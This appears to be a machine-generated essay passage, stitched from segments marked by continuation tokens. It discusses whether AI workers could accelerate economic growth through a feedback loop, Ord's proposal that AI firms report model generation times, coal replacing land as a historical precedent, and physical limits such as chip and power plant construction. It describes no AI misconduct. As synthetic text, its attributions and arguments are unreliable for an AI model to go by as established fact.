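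Measuring the loop directly might give earlier warning. Ord suggests that AI companies should report how long each generation takes, especially the time needed to train new models. A steady fall in generation time would show that the loop was speeding up, but not how much more it would speed up, because generation time might soon reach its minimum.

### The closest precedent

AI workers are more like the feedback between population and technology than like any particular invention. This makes the historical record somewhat relevant even if farming and industry had quite different causes, because the feedback may have operated in both eras.

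Coal is the best precedent for how the feedback could become stronger, because it made English growth less dependent on a fixed supply of land. Human labour now limits growth in much the same way as land once did, since a richer economy can no longer easily get more of it, and AI would loosen that limit.

Coal never replaced land completely, because people still needed land to grow food, and growth settled at a few percent a year instead of accelerating without end. Whether AI would cause a modest rise in growth or an explosion depends on whether it would replace human labour more completely than coal replaced land. The historical cases cannot resolve this, because people did essential work in all of them.

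Past accelerations are also a poor guide to how fast an AI-driven one would be. The earlier feedback depended on people having children, so even the fastest-growing populations took about a generation to double. AI workers would remove that limit. The new limit would be how quickly firms could build chips, power stations and robots, and finish the experiments needed to improve AI.
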